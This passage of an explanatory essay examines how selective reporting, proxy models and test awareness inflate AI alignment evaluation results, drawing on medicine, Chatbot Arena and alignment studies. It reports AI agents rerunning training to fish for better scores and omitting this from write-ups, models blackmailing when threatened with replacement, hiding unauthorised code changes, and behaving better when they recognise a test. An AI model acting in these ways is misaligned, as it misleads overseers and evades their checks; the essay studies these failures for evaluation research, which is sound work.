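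Even choices that seem too technical to mention can matter. *Flexibility in reaction time analysis* (Morís Fernández and Vadillo, 2020) studied only how researchers prepare data before analysing it, for example how they treat unusually slow responses. Combining several preparation methods could easily raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 17%. Safety researchers make similar decisions when a transcript breaks off, a judge model gives an unclear verdict or the model says it seems to be in a test.

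Selection can inflate results even when a paper reports every test, if readers look only at the highlights. In *Ignored evident multiplicity harms replicability*, Zeevi, Astashenko and Benjamini (2020) examined 100 psychology papers, each with one result that another team had tried to replicate. The papers contained an average of 77.7 statistical tests, counting those that readers could infer from the text and tables, and only 8 papers adjusted for the number of tests in any way. When Zeevi and colleagues adjusted the original results, only 1 of the 21 that were no longer significant had replicated, compared with 31 of the 67 that were still significant.

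Those 31 are only 46% of the 67, so passing the adjustment didn't guarantee that a result would hold up. But the adjustment did identify results that were very unlikely to hold up. Outsiders could make it because the papers showed how many tests there were. Readers can do something similar with a long system card that reports dozens of safety scores, but not with one sentence about one score.

### What complete records revealed in medicine

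Measuring selective reporting directly requires both the published and the unpublished results. Medicine has such records because companies have to send their trials to a regulator before they can sell a drug. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

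The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as negative. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

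Selective publication made the antidepressants look 32% more effective on average, and between 11% and 69% more effective for individual drugs. Each drug still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials in the FDA's files. A company's report could similarly exaggerate how well an alignment technique works, even if the technique does work.

The 11 trials published as positive show why readers need to know what the researchers originally planned to measure, as well as which experiments they ran. The FDA's files recorded those plans. Without that information, a trial that failed on its main measure can appear to be a success because of its result on another.

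*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to have favourable overall conclusions.

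These studies scored no worse on most of the usual measures of quality, and they were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment. The difference in results may have come from things these measures miss, including weak comparison treatments and selective reporting. Companies may also fund trials mainly when they already expect a product to work. The review shows that company funding is associated with better results, but not how much of the difference is due to bias.

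AI companies resemble drug companies in that they test their own products and decide what to publish. The comparison fails in several other ways, and they don't all favour the same conclusion:

- No regulator holds a file of every ablation that an AI company has run. Nobody can calculate the equivalent of 94% and 51%, so the medical figures can't be used to correct a claim about an alignment technique.
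- A drug trial can take years and needs patients, while a company can fine-tune and test a small model in hours. AI companies therefore have many more results to choose from.
- Drug companies need positive trials to get a product approved. An AI company can sell its model whether or not a particular dataset made it safer, which gives it less reason to exaggerate the effect of that dataset.
- AI companies use ablations to decide how to train their next model. If they fool themselves, they waste money and may release a less safe product. This is a reason to be careful in private, but not necessarily to publish failures.
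- The antidepressants had modest effects, so a moderate bias could change the picture a good deal. Some alignment results, such as the fall from 22% to about 1% in Anthropic's research, are much larger than the usual variation between runs.

Lundh and colleagues also had independent studies to compare with the industry's. For most alignment techniques used in frontier models there are none.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

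Machine learning has no equivalent of the FDA's files, but it has plenty of examples of selective reporting. *Questionable practices in machine learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 40 practices that can distort a model's reported results, including training on test questions, choosing a weak baseline and reporting only the tests on which a model does well. The paper doesn't measure how common each practice is. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, similarly finds room for choice at every stage of testing a model.

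The best-documented case of companies choosing among many versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many unreleased versions on the site and had no obligation to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Counting the site's separate ranking for image tasks, Meta's total was 43.

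Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own models on the site. They disclose this in the paper and say that their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private versions' scores, so they estimated the advantage by simulation. Their figures are inconsistent. In one passage they say that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another they say that testing 20 raises it by about 50. They also submitted two copies of one Cohere model to the site under different names, without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

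Arena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our response*. It said the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation unrelated to the site. It calculated that testing 50 versions would inflate the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that even this would fade as visitors voted on the released model. It argued that any larger gain would have to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. It also said that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024.

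Arena was right about the identical copies, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and chance would produce a gap of 17 points or more about one time in four. The experiment still shows that a company could climb a few places by entering the same model twice and keeping the higher score. This could happen with only ordinary noise and some closely ranked competitors, even if the voting had no large flaw.

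Singh and colleagues' estimate is larger than Arena's partly because they let the versions differ in true quality as well as luck, whereas Arena counted only luck. By the formula for the best of N, their 50 points from 20 versions implies a standard deviation of about 27 points, while Arena's 11 points from 50 versions implies about 5. In a second experiment, two variants of a larger Cohere model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, which suggests that real differences can be substantial. That gap is bigger than chance would usually produce, so the higher scorer would probably keep some of its advantage on a fresh test. It could be a better model, or only one better suited to the site's voters.

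Once a model is public, Arena automatically collects new votes on it, which correct the inflation just as retesting the winner would. If Arena pools them with the old votes, the inflation shrinks slowly. A model chosen using 2,000 votes would still have about half of its inflation after another 2,000. Arena has said that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

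Singh and colleagues had also asked the site to publish the score of every version and to stop companies from withdrawing any. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first reply didn't address this request. He argued that letting companies drop dozens of low scores encourages them to game the ranking and hides useful information about how well they are doing. Even if fresh votes correct the winner's score, the public won't learn from them that 26 other versions did worse.

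A company's alignment ablation has neither safeguard. Nobody outside the company can keep testing the winning recipe against the baseline, the way visitors to Chatbot Arena keep testing the released model against its rivals.

### When AI models run the experiments

AI models can now run training experiments themselves, which makes it easy to try many variants. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, describes an early test of how well they do this. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a post-training method that improved on a strong baseline. It then compared the results with those of a recent method, devised by human researchers, that neither model had seen.

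Sol's method achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement after Epoch AI adjusted for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's achieved none. Yet both models reported inflated results. When they failed to make progress, they reran nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score, as in the best-of-20 problem.

The transcripts make this harder to excuse as an oversight, because both models had noted that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

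Both write-ups also described in detail new methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. In a later round, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly reimplementing the human method, which it had probably seen in training. It did not disclose this.

This was one task with a few models, and it measured general performance, not safety. But the same thing could happen in alignment research if a company has an agent test hundreds of datasets and report the best. By the earlier formula, if σ were 5, the best of 1,000 useless versions would look about 16 points better than it was, compared with 9 for the best of 20. The inflation grows slowly as more versions are tested, but at least one false success becomes almost certain. An employee who reads only the agent's summary might then repeat the claim in a system card in good faith.

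Automation also makes the problem easier to detect. People often forget or never write down the variants they abandoned, but an agent's transcripts and training logs can record every attempt. Epoch AI found the reruns because its researchers checked those records instead of relying on the write-ups.

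## Does a better test score mean a better-aligned model?

A technique can greatly reduce misbehaviour on a test without making the model much better aligned, even if the reduction appears in every training run and the baseline was well tuned. The training may have resembled the test, the company may have chosen the released version because it passed the test, or the model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

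Repeating the experiment doesn't solve any of these problems. In the earlier example with 20 versions of a safety dataset, about half of the best version's 13.2-point lead was luck, which would disappear in a fresh test. If that half were instead a real improvement that applies only to this kind of test, a fresh run would still show the full 13.2-point lead, but only about 6.6 points would carry over to other situations. This could happen if, for instance, the model had learned to be careful whenever an email mentions its replacement.

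### When the training resembles the test

Some resemblance between training data and tests is unavoidable. Companies train models to refuse harmful requests and also test them on harmful requests, which is mostly fine because real users send similar ones. The resemblance is a bigger problem for rare, high-stakes behaviour such as sabotage, where both the training examples and the tests are invented. A model can learn what the invented scenarios have in common without learning much that applies to a real workplace. For example, Anthropic's training on scenarios like its blackmail test improved the score on that test but not on broader measures.

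Training of this kind may also teach a model to recognise tests. When Anthropic reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour late in RL, it found comments about being tested, mostly in environments about high-stakes decisions by agents. In one, the model wrote that it was being tested on whether it would falsify financial documents to preserve its existence. It made similar comments in the alignment tests. Anthropic suspects the comments are related to its expanded harmlessness training, which covered behaviours broadly similar to those Anthropic tests for.

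### Choosing a model because it passed

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, imagines a developer whose training ideas are mostly bad, so that 90% of the models it trains are misaligned. Suppose that 90% of aligned models pass its test and 10% of misaligned models do. The chance that a model which passes is aligned is then:

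P(aligned | passes) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Passing the test raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries an unrelated idea, the first model to pass still has a 50% chance of being aligned, no matter how many failed before it. Discarding the models that fail therefore doesn't by itself make the test useless. The test loses much more of its value if the developer gives one model many chances to pass, or uses the results to train it.

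| How the developer uses the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a model which passes is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests each model once | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Tests ten snapshots of a model and releases one that passes | Almost 100% | 65% | 15% |
| Trains every model until it passes, without improving its alignment | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A snapshot is a copy of the model saved during training. The second row assumes that a model's ten snapshots are either all aligned or all misaligned, and that each passes or fails independently. The last row is the worst case, in which passing provides no information. Real training usually improves alignment somewhat while also teaching the model to pass, so most companies will be between these cases.

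*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with a prize for translating a phrase into French. If someone asks passers-by without warning, the first person who can translate it probably speaks French. If a poster announces the phrase in advance, people can look up the translation, so the winner is no more likely than anyone else to speak French. The essay also considers a much weaker test, which aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. If only 1% of models are aligned, a model that passes this test has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

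### The dispute over the Claude 4 system card

In May 2025, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, its first with a detailed alignment assessment. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubted that the methods in the card would have prevented the release of a misaligned model. Anthropic had run the same tests on many snapshots and used the results to guide training. From this, nostalgebraist inferred that Anthropic's unstated rule was to keep training until the model passed enough of the tests, then release it. Any model released under that rule will pass most of the tests, whether or not it is aligned.

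A model might pass alignment tests because it recognises them and behaves well in order to be released. It might also have learned to behave well in the tested situations while still misbehaving in others. nostalgebraist doubted that Opus 4 was deceiving its testers, but said very little of this doubt came from evidence in its system card, because a deceptive model could have produced the same results.

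The Opus 4 system card reports that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, examined an early snapshot of the model and advised against releasing it. Apollo didn't test the released version. Anthropic counted how often the model mentioned being tested, but in only one of its evaluations. nostalgebraist asked for more outside testing of the final model, and for some tests that Anthropic would run only on that model and not use to guide training. The card should also have explained what each test would have found if the model had been misaligned.

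One of the report's authors replied that the assessment relied mostly on searching for inputs that made the model misbehave, so the tests changed as the model did. This search revealed Opus 4's tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative, and Anthropic never built a fixed test for it. The author also said that the team hadn't worked very hard at repeatedly adjusting the model to do better on the assessment. Apart from some general measures, the team hadn't tried to fix the blackmail, because it didn't understand the cause and considered training on similar scenarios too narrow a patch. The author accepted nostalgebraist's description for more mundane behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and conceded that changing the tests only delays the problem, since a company could still train a model until its best search found nothing.

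Another author said the real rule was to continue until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. If the team had drawn heavily on one test in training, it would focus on a different one when judging the model. The team hadn't strictly separated training evidence from test evidence or saved any test for the end, but this author thought it had done enough to avoid a serious problem. Anthropic had also tested earlier models and early snapshots, and a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some point.

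The authors also stressed that the assessment was not a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. One said that such a case would rest mainly on Opus 4's limited capabilities, and that the model wasn't aligned enough for a case based mostly on alignment. The assessment was meant to show people what the team was seeing, including what made it nervous. One commenter doubted that a company without a good procedure for today's models would find one for more capable models.

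The blackmail results support the authors' account of this release. Anthropic released Opus 4 even though it often resorted to blackmail in testing, which would be strange if the company had trained the model until it passed the test. But nostalgebraist's criticism applies better to Anthropic's later work, in which it trained two models on scenarios resembling its honeypots and chose between datasets by the resulting honeypot scores.

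The reply about safety cases has also become less relevant. Later in 2025, Anthropic published its *2025 pilot risk report*, which draws partly on alignment audits and so does use test results as evidence of safety. According to the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the report argues that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was very low. The report also covers Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The talk explains that Anthropic avoided the term "safety case" because it implies a level of rigour that AI safety hasn't reached. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

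### When a model recognises the test

In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model called out or refused a suspicious scenario in about 13% of transcripts. Anthropic used another model to filter out obviously unrealistic messages, which reduced signs of test awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%.

Outside testers saw the same pattern. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models, so it may have been more likely to mention a test without being better at recognising one. Apollo Research found that Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. It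 also found deception in 0% of cases, compared with up to 12% for other models, but couldn't rule out that test awareness was part of the reason.

Anthropic ran the suppression experiments mentioned earlier to find out whether recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. It identified 14 patterns of internal activity associated with ideas such as fiction, fake content and being tested, then suppressed each one while the model worked on honeypot scenarios.

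| Test | How often the model mentioned a test | Normal rate of misbehaviour | Rate with one pattern suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the pattern |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the general honeypots, suppressing ten random patterns produced no misbehaviour, so the increase in misbehaviour there probably wasn't just a result of disrupting the model. But the effect varied widely between tests. Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time on the general honeypots, so the most effective suppression undid most of the improvement from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time, and suppression undid only a small part of the improvement.

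Sonnet 4.5 never did worse than Sonnet 4 on the general honeypots, which is weak reassurance because with 100 prompts the margin of error on the difference between 9% and 11% is about 8 points. However, 9% is the highest of 14 results, so it may be partly due to chance. Anthropic also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve scheming: recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. Even then, the model would behave worse without the reminder.

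A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, reached a similar conclusion. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a member of the Apollo team, describes how the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Removing passages about being tested increased covert behaviour, and inserting such passages reduced it. The effect was statistically clear but partial. Some of the alignment training also at least doubled test awareness, which kept rising even when the team removed training examples that mentioned tests.

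Models that recognise tests are a serious problem for ablations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If a technique raises recognition from 10% to 40% and changes nothing else, measured misbehaviour falls from 18% to 12%. The technique would appear to remove a third of misbehaviour without changing what the model does in real use.

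Removing test-like material from alignment training wouldn't be enough to prevent this. In a March 2026 follow-up, OpenAI reported that awareness of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an RL run that was aimed at capabilities and contained no alignment environments. It also reported results from a test of whether a model falsifies records. Between the end of that run and the release of o3, misbehaviour on this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI said it couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

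Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks a grader rewards. They used SDF to train two copies of a model on opposite claims. In one set of documents, the grader rewards a behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is:

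grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the other authority favours it

A large positive gap means the model follows what it believes the grader rewards. On two honesty tests, these beliefs changed the behaviour of a snapshot from late in RL much more than that of an early one. The result shows that a model can do well on an honesty test because it believes the grader rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues warn that a good score may then fail to separate aligned models from those that will behave badly elsewhere. The snapshots had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how much released models depend on such beliefs.

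In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested, which suggests that test awareness may not matter much. But a model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model in the study distinguished between tests and real use in some of its layers.

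*Value Leakage* (2026) describes an easy check that needs no access to a model's internals. The researchers measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then repeated the experiment with a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. It would have changed little if the models had already assumed they were being tested, so they probably hadn't. A company could add the same note for both versions of a model in an ablation. If the note made little difference to either version, that could mean recognising tests doesn't affect the behaviour, or that both versions had already recognised the test.

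Test awareness has become a bigger problem since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested. Anthropic also found significant rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model didn't always express. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo Research gave test awareness as a reason it couldn't properly evaluate the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

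### New failures after the blackmail tests

After Claude improved on the blackmail test, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers for other failures in simulated workplaces. It found models secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

In the code scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with its assigned task in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did. Several Claude models intervened without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. Test awareness didn't reliably improve behaviour here, since Gemini hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that it might be in a test and in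 4 of the other 8.

Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adapted the scenarios to some of the models, so their figures don't fairly rank the models or estimate how often these failures happen in real use. But the study shows that a model can pass the blackmail test and still override its users in a different situation.

### What a held-out evaluation can establish

A test is strictly held out if nobody used it to design, train or select the model. If a technique also improves the score on such a test, the developers can't have produced the improvement by tailoring their data to the test or by trying versions until one passed. This is much better evidence that the technique works beyond the cases they had in mind, particularly if a different team wrote the test and it involves a different kind of task. A test written by the same team with the same AI model may share features with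 the training data even if no scenario appears in both.

A model may recognise a test as a test even if the test was kept out of its training. A good score also doesn't show how the model behaves in situations the test leaves out, or rule out rare failures in those it includes. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar situations.

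A held-out test also becomes less useful with repeated use. If a model fails, the company will probably try to fix the problem and run the test again, so the test then guides training. nostalgebraist acknowledged this and suggested that companies use some tests much less often, ideally only once, after development is finished. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a response to the essay on validation, argues that some measures of alignment are more useful in training and others are better saved for testing. A company that trains on all its best measures may get a better model, but will have less evidence of how good it is.

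## Do the results carry over to other models and other companies?

Even a strictly held-out test measures only the model it is run on. In most alignment ablations, as in Anthropic's blackmail research, that model is a proxy for the one the company releases, and it may be smaller, older or only partly trained. Another company that tries the technique on its own model is extrapolating further.

### Why a proxy model can mislead

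When a company runs an ablation on a proxy model, it measures the component's effect under the proxy's training recipe and assumes the effect would be about the same in the released model. This assumption can fail because the models differ in size, because the released model goes through more training afterwards, or because the component interacts with something in the released model that the proxy lacked.

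Testing on a small model can hide an effect as well as exaggerate one. Baines and colleagues used SDF to teach models a set of rules during midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. The documents changed the behaviour of models with 12 billion to 110 billion parameters, but had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any amount from 1 million to 50 million tokens. In the optimiser research described earlier, by contrast, one team found that the benefit shrank as models grew.

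Later training can remove an effect that was real when the researchers measured it. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI systems with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. The comparison favoured the documents, which supplied 5.12 million tokens to learn from, while the questions and answers supplied 0.19 million. The advantage disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals.

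Later training can undo a technique's effect even when both serve the same goal. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, researchers taught the open model gpt-oss-20b a short constitution that included a rule to be honest, using SDF, then SFT, then RL that rewarded following the constitution. On one set of factual questions, lying fell after the first two stages but returned close to its original rate after the third. But the paper also cites a study in which the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further RL.

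Interactions between components are harder to anticipate, because a small part of the training recipe can matter. Baines and colleagues trained the 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about their rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the rules and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the rules and profit later conflicted, the model followed the rules 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. The two versions still described and endorsed the rules about equally often in conversation, so a company that tested only conversation would have missed the change.

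The type of post-training mattered too. In a Gemma model with 26 billion parameters, the documents raised rule-following by 34 points when the next stage was SFT, but by only 8 points when it was RL without written reasoning. A company that runs its ablation with SFT because it is cheaper, then trains the released model with RL, could overestimate how much the documents improve that model's rule-following.

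### Model Spec Midtraining

A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants its model to behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns more from examples of good behaviour if it has already been trained on text explaining the reasons for that behaviour. The team, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, trained models on synthetic documents discussing a spec, then fine-tuned them on conversations that followed the spec.

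In a toy experiment, the team wrote two specs that prescribed the same preferences among cheeses, one because the cheeses were affordable and the other because they were American. It trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred affordable options in areas such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

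For the main safety experiment, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They tested two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters in scenarios like the blackmail test, where an email agent threatened with replacement can leak data or endanger an employee. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the model's reasoning cut misbehaviour from 68% to 48% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 14% in Qwen3. Adding the documents before fine-tuning brought the rates down to 5% and 7%. They averaged the results over four training seeds, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

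These experiments are weaker evidence about a frontier company's training than the percentages make them seem. The team also varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With enough data, fine-tuning Qwen3 on conversations with reasoning worked about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions were close to zero by then, so the test may have been too easy to show a remaining difference. But frontier companies do a great deal of post-training, and a benefit that appears only when there is little of it might not be present in their released models. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the researchers hadn't tested the method against RL and had studied only one form of misalignment.

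The order of training also differed from the normal method. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that the Qwen models in the safety experiment had gone through instruction training before they were trained on the documents. The team wanted to know whether the method would help finished models.

#### Repeating the experiment

Baines and colleagues both repeated Li and colleagues' experiments and tried the same idea on other models.

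They began by running the safety scenarios again on the models that Li and colleagues had released.

| Training | Qwen2.5, reported | Qwen2.5, tested again | Qwen3, reported | Qwen3, tested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment training by the team | 68% | 67.4% | 54% | 50.9% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 48% | 47.9% | 14% | 14.0% |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 3.3% | 7% | 10.7% |

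All six figures came within 4 points of the originals. This confirms the scores of those models, but not that the same recipe would produce similar scores again, so Baines and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning. The main result held up well. Their Qwen2.5 models misbehaved 6% of the time with the documents and 44% without them, and their Qwen3 model misbehaved 10.9% of the time with the documents. However, they started from the released weights of the document stage, so nobody has yet repeated that stage for the safety experiment.

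Li and colleagues released code and data, but Baines and colleagues found that the release lacked the training code, the general instruction data and the examples for one experiment. They rebuilt these from descriptions in the original paper. So even when a paper's code is available, outsiders may be able to check the scores but have to guess at some of the training.

The missing examples were part of a robustness test in which some of the fine-tuning conversations contradicted the spec. Li and colleagues had found that the documents protected the model against such examples. In the replication, Qwen2.5's misbehaviour rate rose from 6% to 31% when contradictory examples made up 2% of the data. When they made up 20%, it reached 67%, the same as with no alignment training. The documents still helped, since without them the rate was already 65% when 2% of the examples were contradictory. Qwen3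 was much more resistant and returned to its starting rate only when contradictory examples made up 80% of the data.

Part of the disagreement comes from the original paper. Its graph of the robustness test starts at a misbehaviour rate of about 50% for the Qwen2.5 model trained on the documents, but another of its graphs shows 5% for the same model. A model that already misbehaves half the time has little room to get worse, so it looks robust. Baines and colleagues noticed this only because they could test the released model.

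#### The cheese experiment on six models

Baines and colleagues also extended the cheese experiment to six small open models. Li and colleagues' idea is that documents change what a model learns from the conversations, so the documents should have more effect when the conversations about cheese follow than when they don't. The interaction measures this:

interaction = (both − conversations only) − (documents only − neither)

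Each term is the model's score for favouring affordable or American things. If the documents make a model more pro-American by themselves, the two brackets are equal and the interaction is zero.

| Model | Interaction for affordability | Interaction for America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 points | +16.0 points |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
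| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

Seven of the twelve interactions were significantly above zero, one of them only marginally. Mistral-Nemo showed the strongest effect for affordability but almost none for America, and Llama showed the reverse. Baines and colleagues call the effects small and inconsistent at this scale.

Some of the inconsistency may be noise. The team trained each version once, and the interaction combines the scores of four versions. If those scores vary independently between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the interaction's 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, and only two of the twelve results exceed it. The experiment is good evidence that the effect isn't reliably large, but not that any particular model lacks it.

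*It's Just a Small Weapon* tested a related method with three constitutions, and none of them reduced harmful behaviour on the same family of agent tests. The models trained on two of the constitutions misbehaved somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' figures, because their spec addressed self-preservation, which the tests provoke, while the constitutions covered honesty, harm, cheating on evaluations, cheese and favouring America. A plausible reading is that documents help with the problems they discuss and that a general list of rules isn't enough. One of the study's three researchers works at Anthropic, so the disappointing result didn't come entirely from outside the company.

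### The same idea at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI tried a related method that came from outside the large companies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about AI. Adding more documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect without removing it.

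In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of these documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The team trained one version on 230,000 stories and articles about AI systems that act well, another on 230,000 about AI systems that act badly, and a third on neither. They then gave all three SFT and RL for mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

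On the original multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than in Tice and colleagues' work. In agent tests, their average scores didn't differ significantly. More surprisingly, in conversation both sets of documents left the model at least as well aligned as the version without documents, and on one test the documents about bad AI helped more than those about good AI.

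If OpenAI had left out the version trained on documents about bad AI, it could have reported that documents about good AI improve alignment in conversation. The comparison suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have helped. OpenAI trained each version only once, so it can't rule out chance as the cause of the smaller differences.

OpenAI changed several things at once, including the model, the amount of post-training and when it introduced the documents, so Tice and colleagues' figures could be right for their models even though the benefit mostly disappeared at OpenAI. OpenAI says that earlier training, more documents or a different kind of document might work better.

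Three months later, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team described trying Li and colleagues' approach on Gemini 3 Flash, in a post on which Chloe Li gave feedback. The team kept the two main stages, training first on documents about how Gemini behaves and then on conversations in which an assistant behaves that way. It also took much of its data pipeline from Anthropic's blackmail research, including the step that rewrites each response.

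The team replaced the model spec with a bulleted list of good traits, and usually started from a pretrained model. It mixed its synthetic conversations with Gemini's ordinary SFT data, because training on them alone could make the model behave oddly. Each synthetic conversation was a single exchange in which a user asked for difficult advice. The safety tests involved other situations, such as a therapist talking to a deluded client, an agent under pressure to meet a target and an agent threatened with replacement.

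The conversations improved results on all the safety tests, by amounts the DeepMind team describes as mild to significant. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the conversations. General ability stayed about the same. These results support the broad idea on a frontier company's model, but the conversations helped more reliably than the documents, whereas in Li and colleagues' Qwen2.5 experiment the documents accounted for most of the improvement.

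The team spent many weeks of staff time before getting a positive result from the documents, and training on them often badly damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to help, although Li and colleagues had succeeded with models that already had instruction training. Early versions of Gemini could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team reports these failures, and a reader who saw only the final result would think the method was much easier to transfer than it was.

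Some failures could have been mistaken for successes. One early dataset trained the model to ask for clarification so often that it did so even for "What is 1+1?". Another lacked examples of tool use, and the model became worse at using tools. In a test that gives an agent the chance to break rules, a model that can no longer use its tools does no harm. It may even give a made-up reason for not acting, which can look like a principled refusal.

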